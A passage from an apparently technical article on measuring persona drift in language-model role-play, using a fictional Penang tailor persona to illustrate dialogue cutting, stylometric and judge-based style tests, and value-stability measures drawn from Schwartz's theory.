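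*k*ᵢ = ⌊*i* · *t* / (*n* − 1)⌋, for *i* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1

where *t* is the number of turns, *n* is the number of cuts, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 turns and ten cuts, the questions come after turns 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102.

Gaston had 1,370 test questions, which makes 13,700 answers over ten cuts. If each answer needed its own new conversation, the model would first have to write 694,590 replies to reach the right depth. With cutting, it writes 102. It still has to read the earlier dialogue before each answer, but reading is much faster than writing.

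Cutting also has a drawback, because one unlucky conversation may affect thousands of answers. If Gaston breaks character at turn 9, every question at every later cut follows that slip. The experiment had only two dialogues for each combination of model, persona and script. Leins and colleagues ran 25 conversations per combination, which gives a better idea of how much conversations vary.

Cutting also allows a fairer comparison between the two scripts, because the same questions follow both, and the difference between the scripts is smaller here. Answers to questions about the character's life and expertise got worse with length after both kinds of dialogue, with no significant difference between the two. The models' personality scores also moved away from the character's known profile, again generally without a significant difference. However, the scores after task dialogues were significantly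 closer to those of the model without a persona. The faster loss in task dialogues is therefore clearest in the task replies themselves, and it is less certain how much of it remains when the user turns back to the character.

In a cut dialogue, which is one form of side branch, the tester copies the conversation up to some point, asks a probe in the copy, records the answer and throws the copy away. The 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues similarly replaced the user's message with a probe and then continued from the original message. Probes in the main conversation would act as reminders and make the persona look more stable than it is. If the niece asks at turn 10 what her aunt's grandson can't eat, the word "peanuts" enters the transcript, and the model can copy it at turn 20.

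Luo and Laban also use side branches, and they need no answer key. They ask the persona three questions before the conversation starts and repeat them at later turns. The questions are about the principles behind its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. For each question,

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ))

*A*₀ is the first answer, *A*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* turns each into an embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a drift of 0 means the embedding model detects no change in content. The method takes little compute and works for any persona. Luo and Laban used it and found that relabelling the transcript reduced GPT-4o-mini's drift on the stress question by 0.042 on average, a medium to large effect relative to the variation between conversations.

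But nobody can say what 0.042 would mean for Mei Ling, because the measure doesn't show which property moved. Suppose she first says, "Safe first. Then what my mother did." Two later answers could be:

| Later answer | What changed |
|---|---|
| "Oh, I always put safety first, and then of course our wonderful family traditions!" | Style |
| "Fun first. Then what my mother did." | Values |

Each answer gets a single number, and the second answer's might well be lower because it repeats nearly every word of the original. Luo and Laban assume that rephrasing the same content hardly changes its embedding. If that is right, the measure will tend to miss changes of style, which are largely changes of phrasing. If it is wrong, the number mixes changes in style with changes in values.

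Like line-to-line consistency, the measure does not use the profile, so a repeated mistake counts as stability. Embedding distance can help a tester choose which transcripts to read, but the tester still has to check them against the claims from the profile to find out what went wrong. All three questions also elicit self-descriptions, and Leins and colleagues note that these can stay steady while behaviour in the conversation slips.

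### What to run beside it

Only a comparison with the no-persona baseline can show the direction in which a persona drifts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the personas' answers became more like the default assistant's, rather than more random. They used software to find groups of words that distinguished the two sets of answers, such as "magnificent" in Gaston's and "As an AI" in the default assistant's. The number of distinguishing groups fell by 41% between the first cut and the last (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

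This return to the default can look like an improvement to a developer who tracks only helpfulness and safety. Models with a persona generally followed instructions less well than the same models without one. One likely reason is that an answer can fit the character without meeting the request. Asked for a five-day trip to Vienna, Mei Ling might say "Three days is enough. Wear proper shoes," which sounds like her but doesn't give the user an itinerary. As the interview dialogues went on, the personas' answers to general requests improved until they matched the baseline's, and the personas refused more harmful requests.

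The evidence for this trade-off varies in quality. On general requests, the judge's choices agreed with a human's only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12), partly because both answers were often equally good. IFBench, which tests requirements such as "use at least four different coordinating conjunctions", is more reliable because a program does the scoring. The personas were generally less accurate than the baseline there too, but their accuracy did not rise steadily as the personas faded. In long task dialogues, the gap closed because the baseline got worse.

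For that reason, the no-persona baseline also has to go through the whole script. If testers compared Mei Ling at turn 60 with the baseline at turn 0, they would count the ordinary effects of a long conversation as loss of persona.

The choice of set-up may affect which models look best. In the study with scripted users, larger models lost less of their persona than smaller ones from the same family, though they still lost some. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), in which models talked to each other, reports more drift in larger models. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. A drift score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the conversation that produced it.

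### A schedule for Mei Ling

A workable test for Mei Ling uses two scripts of 60 messages. In one, the user asks for help with recipes, trains and household bills. In the other, the user asks about her childhood, work and neighbours. Both scripts leave out her name and the facts in her profile, because the baseline would pick them up. They also avoid weddings, career choices and meals for the boy, which belong in the probes, and give her no good reason to change her mind.

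| Run | System prompt | Script |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mei Ling's profile | Errands |
| B | Mei Ling's profile | Interview |
| C | None | Errands |
| D | None | Interview |

Each run takes place five times, with the messages in a different order each time but the same five orders for Mei Ling and the baseline. The tester cuts every conversation at six points:

| Cut after turn | Replies to score for style | Reason for the cut |
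|---|---|---|
| 0 | The probe answers only | Shows what the profile achieves with no conversation before it |
| 5 | 1–5 | Falls within the length of an ordinary conversation |
| 10 | 6–10 | Comes soon after fidelity fell in the published task dialogues |
| 20 | 11–20 | Comes after the published task and interview results separated |
| 40 | 21–40 | Tests a long session |
| 60 | 41–60 | Tests a very long session |

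At each cut, the niece asks one question in each of three side branches. In one, she asks whether to leave the bank for a surf school. In another, she asks which Saturday to book for the wedding (14 August, 21 August or 4 September 2027) and adds that the August dates are cheaper. In the third, she asks whether to make satay with peanut sauce when the boy comes to dinner. No branch contains another branch's question or answer.

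The schedule takes 1,200 replies in the main conversations and 360 probe answers. Giving every probe its own new conversation would take 8,100 replies, plus the same 360 answers. The model should run at the same temperature (the setting that controls how much its wording varies between attempts) as the real chatbot will use. At turn 0 neither script has started, so Mei Ling answers each probe ten times under identical conditions. The spread of those answers shows how much her answers vary without any prior conversation.

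If she offers an August wedding at turn 0, the profile failed from the start and there is no drift to explain. If she chooses September until turn 20 and then switches to August in several of the five errand conversations, while the baseline has chosen the cheap dates throughout, she has probably moved toward the default assistant. If the baseline also chooses September, her choice is probably weak evidence that she is following her customs, and the tester needs to supply a stronger reason to choose August.

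Finally, the tester can replace the script with a live partner for a few 20-turn conversations, with the niece played by two different models and, if possible, some real people. If Mei Ling stays in character with the script and with one model but not with the other, the partner is a more likely cause than the length of the conversation.

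## Testing style

According to her profile, Mei Ling speaks in short sentences and a dry tone. A program can check sentence length by dividing the number of words by the number of sentences. A reader has to judge the tone, because the dryness of "Marry him, then. He has a car" comes from offering the car as a reason to marry, not from any single word.

Besides sentence length, a program can count the different words in every thousand and search for the persona's favourite phrases or words the persona would never use. It can also gauge formality from contractions, slang, exclamation marks and words such as "please". But no single count identifies a voice. Mei Ling could keep her short sentences and still sound far too excited, with replies like "Great question! You can do it! So exciting!" *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite personal stories, instead looks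 at the pattern such features form together.

### Telling personas apart by counting

Stylometry measures writing style through counts like these, and authorship verification uses them to decide whether two texts have the same author. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) applied both to role-play. Ten model set-ups played eight types of customer, such as an Anxious Inquirer and a Busy Multitasker, in 4,103 conversations with five customer-service agents. Every customer type went through the same five scenarios with each agent.

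The models used two kinds of customer profile. One described the customer with adjectives and sample phrases. The other set a level, from none to high, for each of eight countable features, such as hedging, politeness, filler words and message length. It also included rules against sounding like an assistant.

The first measure ignores those eight features. It records how often each string of two to four characters occurs in the customer's messages, which captures spelling, word endings and common small words. It then compares every pair of conversations:

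AUC = *P*(a same-persona pair is more similar than a different-persona pair)

A score of 1 means that the personas separate perfectly, and 0.5 should mean that they don't separate at all. The second measure, Kendall's *τ*, checks whether the personas differ in the way their profiles specify. Suppose three profiles ask for no hedging, some hedging and a lot, and the personas hedge 1, 4 and 3 times per hundred words. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so *τ* = (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. (Konnelly and colleagues used a version that allows for ties.)

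| Model | AUC, adjectives | AUC, levels | *τ*, adjectives | *τ*, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.315 | 0.604 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 | −0.089 | −0.065 |
| GPT-4o, speaking aloud | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.255 | 0.489 |

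Explicit levels helped in six of the ten set-ups but made little difference for the Gemini and Gemma models. Much of the improvement came from the rules against sounding like an assistant. Removing these rules for GPT-5-mini lowered AUC from 0.652 to 0.518, not far above the 0.453 achieved with adjectives alone.

The design probably explains the scores below 0.5. Each persona met each scenario once per agent, so two conversations by the same persona always came from different scenarios. A fifth of the different-persona pairs shared a scenario, and therefore many of the same details. If shared details always outweigh style, and the personas don't differ in style at all, the expected AUC is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma scored close to this. Topic would cancel out, as Konnelly and colleagues expected it to, only if each persona also repeated each scenario.

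Terse personas like Mei Ling are hard to assess with this kind of measure. The Busy Multitasker and the Tech-Savvy Expert, whose profiles mostly call for the absence of markers, stayed at chance level with every model. Short texts also contain fewer strings to compare, and across the five agents, longer transcripts tended to have higher AUC (*r* = 0.79). Direct counts such as sentence length are therefore safer for Mei Ling than an overall fingerprint. The tester should also pool all her replies from one stretch of the conversation, such as turns 41 to 60, before comparing them with an equal amount of text from another.

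A tester would learn more by comparing Mei Ling with her own answers at turn 0 and with the no-persona baseline than by comparing her with a real tailor from Penang, which would show little. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers in 1,000 texts. An authorship-verification model gave texts by the same blogger an average similarity of 0.756, and texts by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored only about 0.5 against their targets, lower than different bloggers scored against each other. Yet when Sawant compared the imitations with one another, the verification model usually identified which ones shared a target (AUC 0.918). The imitations varied with their targets, but all carried the generating model's own habits.

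### What needs a judge

A model judge with a written rubric usually scores tone and humour. PersonaGym, a benchmark with 200 personas and 10,000 questions, scores each reply from 1 to 5 for "linguistic habits", meaning whether its jargon, syntax, tone and manner suit the persona. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training role-playing models, uses a detailed rubric for the same quality. A reply scores 1 if any generic speaker could have written it, 3 if the persona's way of speaking comes and goes, and 5 if persona-specific syntax, tone and idiom appear throughout. The judge also sees a sample reply for each score.

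This works best for personas with a distinctive way of speaking. One test persona is a 19-year-old farmer from New York who is a fitness freak. Asked about exercise on a camping trip, the trained model opens with "Dude" and closes with "you feel me?" Liao and colleagues prefer this to another model's numbered list, and it does sound less like an assistant. But the persona's one-line description doesn't mention slang. A plain-spoken farmer would fit the description just as well but would probably find it harder to score 5, because the rubric rewards colloquialisms and jargon. Liao and colleagues also trained the model on a rubric very close to the one PersonaGym uses to test it, so its high style scores may partly reflect that training.

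A rubric for Mei Ling should describe dryness instead of distinctiveness. A score of 5 could mean understatement throughout, with no enthusiasm or reassurance. A 3 could mean some dry remarks among stock assistant phrases, and a 1 could mean a reply that is eager to please from start to finish.

A separate test of style is whether people recognise the voice. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had people chat with two hidden partners, one a friend or colleague and the other an impersonator. The 30 players in an all-human version said they relied on writing habits, personality and biographical facts. When a model imitated one of the researchers, 13 of 20 acquaintances picked the real person, which is too few to distinguish from guessing.

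Readers can recognize a persona from cues other than style. Wellyanto and colleagues limited this by assigning topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and banning personal questions unrelated to them. To test Mei Ling's style, the tester can remove references to Penang, tailoring and her grandson, then ask readers which of two replies to the same message is hers.

### Keeping voice apart from everything else

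PersonaGym scores linguistic habits separately from the action a persona chooses and the reasons it gives. These separate scores are more useful than their average. Liao and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on a single reward. The copy rewarded for style scored 4.48 for linguistic habits, and the copy rewarded for persona knowledge scored 4.16. On a second benchmark, RoleMRC, the knowledge copy scored 0.71 for staying within what the character could know, against 0.46 for the style copy. Both copies averaged 0.56 on RoleMRC, so the average alone would not have shown this difference.

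A single rubric can also mix style with knowledge. Liao and colleagues' knowledge rubric gives 0 to a correct answer that is "overly verbose for a simple question", so a chatty Mei Ling who remembers the peanut allergy could fail a memory test because of her style.

Separate headings don't fully solve the problem if one judge scores them all together. In *AdaMARP*, a judge reads the whole dialogue, the profiles and the characters' motives, then gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for speaking style and stability of values. Models that scored low on style generally scored low on values too. Weak models may be worse at both, but a judge that marks down the surf school recommendation for its values might also lower the style score. To avoid this, Sawant called the judge separately for separate questions. A tester can also show the style judge only the two style claims, so that it can't compare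 the advice with the persona's values.

Suppose the niece asks whether to leave the bank, and two versions of Mei Ling reply:

> **A.** "Quit the bank. Open the surf school. You can be careful when you are dead."
>
> **B.** "What a wonderful question! I completely understand how exciting a surf school must sound, but I would really encourage you to keep your steady job at the bank until the new business can reliably support you!"

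A program can fill in the first two rows of the table below. The judges' marks are illustrative.

| Measure | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 15/3 = 5 | 36/2 = 18 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 2 |
| Dryness, from a judge who sees only the style claims | 5 | 1 |
| Security above excitement | Broken | Kept |
| "Is this Mei Ling?", from a judge who sees the whole profile | 3 | 3 |

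The last row gives both replies the same middling mark, although they need different repairs. Reply A sounds like her but has someone else's priorities, while reply B has her priorities but sounds like a customer-service assistant. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a particular person would respond to new situations. Its five-point rubric gives a 2 to replies like A, which keep the person's voice but get the response wrong.

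### Catchphrases and changes of mood

A style score can be too high because the model has kept one obvious habit. Suppose the developer adds to the profile that Mei Ling often says "aiyah", a common exclamation of dismay. Forty turns later she says, "Aiyah! What a fantastic idea! Let's explore some exciting options together." A search for the catchphrase finds it, and a judge looking for idiomatic expressions may reward it too, though nothing else in the reply sounds like her.

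Some evidence suggests that this happens. Konnelly and colleagues found that their models often met the specified levels formulaically, for instance by starting a sentence with "um" or repeating "Thank you so much!" In Sawant's experiment, a judge found 54% of the bloggers' listed traits in one set of imitations but only 43% in the bloggers' own posts. Models had written both the list of traits and the style profiles behind those imitations, so the imitations emphasised the kind of trait the judge was looking for. To guard against this, the tester can count the catchphrase separately and delete it before the judge reads the reply. The tester should also treat a sharp rise in its frequency as a departure from the voice, because saying "aiyah" in every sentence turns Mei Ling into a caricature.

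A test can make the opposite error and penalise a change of tone that the situation calls for, such as gentler and longer replies to a grieving niece. Style also depends on the task. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT adapts its style to the kind of text requested, although it varies less than human writers do. A recipe at turn 50 will therefore differ in style from a remark about the neighbours at turn 5, even if the persona hasn't drifted.

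A fair test therefore compares replies to the same message. The schedule for Mei Ling allows this because each of the five runs puts the script in a different order. A request for a noodle recipe may come at turn 4 in one run and at turn 52 in another. If her sentences average 7 words in the early reply and 15 in the late one, the difference can't be due to the task. One pair of replies may differ by chance, but averaging the difference over all messages that appear both early and late gives a usable measure of drift in style.

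### Drift in coding assistants

*ContextEcho* tests the default assistant persona at different points in long coding sessions. This persona is the polite, impersonal manner a model has when nobody has told it to be someone else. In the main experiment, the researchers gave 23 models from ten organisations the transcript of one real 1,242-turn session, cut at 12 points. At each cut, they asked the same questions in a side branch, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They repeated the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant a typical assistant's disclaimer ("I don't have personal preferences") and 0 meant an unqualified choice, such as Python.

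drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real transcript

On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among models tested at all 12 cuts, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

Across the full set of 25 questions, the size of the gap depended on the topic. In six models that drifted, it averaged 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user, 0.61 on coding, 0.42 on preferences and 0.40 on experiences, but only 0.09 on direct questions about identity, such as "Who are you?" The models still identified themselves correctly, but their answers about themselves became more personal. On plain factual questions, such as "What is 7 times 8?", 21 of 22 models showed no gap.

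Without using a judge, the researchers also measured hedging, expressive phrases, firm commitments, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The main pattern in these features matched the judge's scores. The two measures are not fully independent, because the hedging list includes "I don't have" and the expressive list includes "my favorite", which are close to what the rubric scores. The rubric also combines tone with content. The answer "Python, because the feedback is instant" has a less guarded tone and also states a preference, so the gap can't show that style changed while preferences stayed the same.

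Length is a cleaner measure of style. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about seven times as much after the real transcript as after filler.

Compaction, the condensing of earlier messages into a summary, did not reliably restore the original manner. Across 169 compactions in a larger set of 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which was small enough to count as no change under a limit set in advance. The gap also did not grow steadily, unlike the decline in style over 100 rounds of scripted dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25.

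The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5 over the 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 with the main judge but ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges. Tests in September 2026 with the main judge gave 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Most of the 23 models were reading a transcript they had not written. Its replies came from Claude, so a GPT or Mistral model may have been copying Claude's style rather than losing its own over a long session. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts of unrelated sessions had much the same effect as the real one, which suggests that the kind of text mattered more than a particular session's history. No one has yet tested how far the 23 models drift in sessions where they wrote the replies themselves.

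Mei Ling's tester can check for the same influence with little extra work, because the no-persona baseline has already produced long errand conversations in the default assistant's voice. The tester can put Mei Ling's profile in front of one of them and ask her the next question. If she answers in long, cheerful sentences, the earlier replies can change her style even though she didn't write them. If she stays dry, such replies are a less likely cause of any drift in her own conversations.

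## Testing values

In Mei Ling's profile, security and tradition both rank above excitement. To test whether a model playing her keeps to that ranking, we have to make it choose between excitement and one of the other two, then check whether it chooses the same way forty turns later. Asking about each value separately isn't enough, because the model will agree, as almost anyone would, that a steady income is good, that customs deserve respect and that life needs some fun.

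### Ten values and forty portraits

Researchers who test the values of language models most often borrow a theory from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It divides what people care about into ten basic values, which Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, defines roughly as follows:

| Group | Value | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself |
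| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Hedonism | One's own pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power | Control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety, harmony and stability |
| | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules |
| | Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
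| | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The "excitement" in Mei Ling's profile is close to stimulation, which conflicts with security and tradition, two values that belong to the same group.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values with 40 short descriptions of people. One security item describes a woman who wants to live somewhere safe and avoids danger. The respondent picks one of six answers, which *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) numbers from 1, "not at all like me", to 6, "very much like me".

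Some respondents agree with nearly everything, so the scorer subtracts each respondent's average from their scores. If Mei Ling's answers average 4 overall, 5.5 on security and 2 on stimulation, her scores are +1.5 for security and −2 for stimulation. Each value has only four items on average, which makes individual scores noisy even for people. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.64 (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means that the items for a value agree perfectly). A small change in one persona's score on one value is therefore weak evidence of drift. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) points out that questionnaire scores also often differ from the values a model expresses in open conversation.

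### Two kinds of stability

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) applies two measures of stability from psychology to personas. Let *s*(*p*, *v*, *c*) be persona *p*'s score on value *v* after conversation *c*, and *c*′ a conversation on another topic.

Rank-order stability of value *v* = correlation, across personas, between the rankings by *s*(*p*, *v*, *c*) and by *s*(*p*, *v*, *c*′)

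Ipsative stability of persona *p* = correlation, across values, between the rankings by *s*(*p*, *v*, *c*) and by *s*(*p*, *v*, *c*′)

Rank-order stability measures whether the personas keep their order on one value, for example whether Mei Ling always cares more about tradition than her niece does. Ipsative stability measures whether one persona keeps the same order of values, for example whether Mei Ling always puts tradition above pleasure. Both are 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders being compared are unrelated.

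Suppose three personas hear a joke, and each one's score for pleasure then rises by two points:

| Persona | Security | Tradition | Pleasure before | Pleasure after | Own order before | Own order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niece | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Pleasure, security, tradition | Pleasure, security, tradition |
| Mei Ling | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Security, tradition, pleasure | Security, pleasure, tradition |
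| Neighbour | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Security, tradition, pleasure | Security, pleasure, tradition |

The niece still values pleasure more than the others do, and the neighbour still values it least, so rank-order stability on pleasure is 1. But Mei Ling and the neighbour now rank pleasure above tradition, so their ipsative stability is only 0.5.

Conversely, if a model gives all its personas nearly the same values, each persona may keep the same order of values in every conversation, so ipsative stability is close to 1. But small random differences then determine which persona scores highest on pleasure, so rank-order stability is close to 0.

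### Gandalf after a game of chess

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models that are now old, including Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. Each persona talked to a second copy of the same model about one of five topics, none of which gives the persona a reason to change its values: a grammar correction, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or a game of chess.

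After three generated messages, the researchers asked the persona each questionnaire item in its own side branch, with the answer options in random order. The 60 characters, 40 items, five topics and five repetitions produced 60,000 answers per model.

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the best rank-order stability, at 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B came close on the real people, at 0.46. The Llama 2 and Phi models did much worse.

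Kovač and colleagues also tested Mixtral with the fictional characters in longer conversations. Its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, 22 of them from the persona. Nearly all of the fall came within the first 35 messages. Ipsative stability, however, stayed level and fairly high, which suggested that the characters were becoming more alike. They checked this by comparing each character's order of values with that of Mixtral without a persona, and found that the characters moved closer to it as the conversations got longer. Ipsative stability alone would not have shown this, because Gandalf and Sauron can each look steady while both move toward the default model's values.

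Conversation length may not be the only cause, because Mixtral was talking to another copy of itself. At the longer lengths, the experiment also covered only one model and one set of characters.

For comparison, Kovač and colleagues looked at two long-term studies of people, which found rank-order stability of 0.57 in children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 in adults followed from 20 to 28. The models had an easier test, because the people had years to change while the personas only switched topics, for example from chess to poetry. A model that scores below 0.57 is therefore less stable than people, but a score above 0.66 doesn't show that a model is as stable as they are.

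The researchers also gave the personas three tasks that called for a decision:

| Task | Decision | Best rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | How many of ten silver coins to give a beggar | 0.31 |
| Stealing | Whether to return a lost bag of gold | 0.16 |
| Religion | How much time to set aside for prayer and similar practices | 0.68 |

Model families that were more stable on the questionnaire also tended to be more stable on the donation and religion tasks. The religion task may have been easier because the real people in it included two popes, the Dalai Lama and Stalin, whose answers about prayer should be easy to tell apart. Rank-order stability depends on how much the personas differ, so a tester who compared Mei Ling only with other cautious retired tailors would probably get a low figure even from a good model.

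### What has changed in newer models

Kovač's research group has since tested newer models for the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, where the best rank-order stability is much higher:

| Model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 0.813 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.736 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct | 0.497 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.281 |
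| phi-4 | 0.099 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones because the Flowers Team used new personas, gave each persona in a group a different topic, and added longer contexts of up to 6,000 tokens. But Mixtral, the best model of 2024, scored only 0.281 on the new test, so the improvement is real, though phi-4 is an exception.

The leaderboard doesn't report scores by conversation length, so we can't tell whether the newer models also lose stability as a conversation goes on. No model's answers fit the structure that Schwartz's theory predicts. The best model scores 0.845 on the comparative fit index, a standard measure of fit, and the Flowers Team treats anything above 0.90 as acceptable. A model can therefore rank its personas consistently on "security" even though its answers to the security items don't relate to each other as the theory predicts.

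Models can now give very steady answers. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models with a questionnaire about moral judgments, which is related to values but uses a different theory. Each model answered every question ten times as each of 100 personas, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average standard deviation of repeated answers was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. The models answered each question separately, at a low temperature and with no prior conversation, so the results show how repeatable an answer is at turn 0 but not whether it stays the same later in a conversation.

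Costa and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers differed between personas. Across the 15 models, the size of these differences had almost no correlation with repeatability (*r* = −0.03), so a model that gives repeatable answers may still distinguish its personas poorly.

### Steady, but wrong

Like line-to-line consistency, these measures don't use the profile, so Mei Ling could have the wrong values from the start and still score perfectly on ipsative stability.

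Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They placed each persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The personas then discussed topics such as retirement age and university fees in pairs. Each persona had about six conversations on average, with a summary of the earlier ones as its memory.

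A model judge checked whether each persona's first two conversations expressed the assigned values. It later checked the persona's whole history for changes.

| Model | Assigned values expressed at the start | Values drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the personas in each model had the wrong values almost immediately, and few changed after that. The drift figures are probably too low, because the "whole history" includes the first two conversations, which dilutes any later change. Atif and colleagues also treat their percentages as approximate, since judging values from dialogue is subjective. Even so, the gap between the two columns is too wide for these problems to explain.

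Moderate personas did especially badly. At the start, 19.8% of the personas were in the middle of both scales, but by the end the judge placed only 6.6% to 13.0% there, depending on the model. Many had moved toward traditional and survival values. The topics may have contributed to this shift, because people discussing unemployment benefits or fair prices have reason to talk about economic security.

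Two parts of a profile that don't concern values also seemed to affect the values a persona expressed. The researchers randomly told some personas to be persuasive, and these had three to five times the odds of expressing the wrong values, so instructions about speaking style can change the values expressed. In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing details such as age, country and religion raised GPT-4o's share of faithful personas to 71%. Part of that rise may be due to the sample, which covered all combinations of values evenly and so contained fewer moderates. The result is still a reason to test Mei Ling's value claims with and without "68, a retired tailor in Penang", since the model may be answering from a stereotype of such a woman.

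A persona can also match its profile and still misrepresent the people it stands for. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which studied simulated students with ADHD, therefore distinguishes a persona's stability from how accurately it portrays real people. Mei Ling is fictional, so her tester needs only the profile, but a researcher using her to predict the answers of real women in Penang would need data from those women.

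### Putting two values in conflict

Asking about each value separately doesn't show which one matters more to a persona. Mei Ling can say yes to both "Is it good to have savings?" and "Is it good to try new things?" whichever she values more. The surf school question works better because she has to give up one for the other.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on conflicts of this kind. Each model responded to every dilemma first without a role, then as someone with a stake in one side, then as someone with a stake in the other. In a dilemma about mass surveillance, for example, the roles were a security official and a civil-rights activist. A judge scored how strongly each response expressed the value in question, on a scale from 1 to 6.

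In 93 of 100 model-value combinations, the score was highest in the role that favoured the value, lower without a role and lowest in the opposing role. Scores in the favouring and opposing roles differed by 2.46 points on average, but by only 1.58 for security. Current models can therefore take on an assigned priority quite well in a single reply.

Keeping it through a conversation is harder. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, came close to the case of the niece and the surf school. They used a system prompt to make three open models favour either security or self-direction, and another model played a user who pushed for one of the two over ten turns. To track the result, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates values from the model's internal activity:

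*A*ₜ = *z*ₜ(self-direction) − *z*ₜ(security)

Here *z*ₜ is the standardised score for a value after turn *t*. If *A*ₜ rises, the model has moved toward self-direction. Without any instructions, all three models leaned that way on average. The table shows the change in *A*ₜ from the first turn to the tenth when the system prompt told the model to favour security:

| Model | User also favours security | User favours self-direction |
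|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.25 | +1.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.89 | +1.35 |

Both Llama models moved away from security even when the user agreed with it. A niece who argues for the surf school may speed up the change, but these models changed without such opposition. Liscio and colleagues had not checked the probe against human ratings, and a rise in *A*ₜ can come from either value. Their models are much smaller than the best current ones, and the system prompts named a value instead of describing a whole person.

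The advice to test both directions of a conflict also applies to personas, because a persona who shares the model's leaning is an easy test.

The wording of a dilemma can also favour one side. When Zhang and colleagues added an emergency and demanded an immediate choice, security rose in priority in all ten models and tradition fell in nine. If the niece says that the wedding hall needs an answer within the hour, the aunt may respond more cautiously because of the deadline rather than her profile.

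### Forty tables or ten

Security and tradition are harder to set against each other than security and excitement, because they are on the same side of Schwartz's circle. Zhang and colleagues took their conflicts only from opposing sides. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, likewise excluded most of its candidate dilemmas because they paired neighbouring values. But Mei Ling holds both values, and a wedding can easily force her to choose. Suppose her niece writes:

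> "My savings would pay for forty tables and every course Grandma had at her wedding. Or I could book ten tables, serve something simpler, and keep six months' rent in the bank. The family is happy either way, and I'd enjoy both the same. Which would you choose?"

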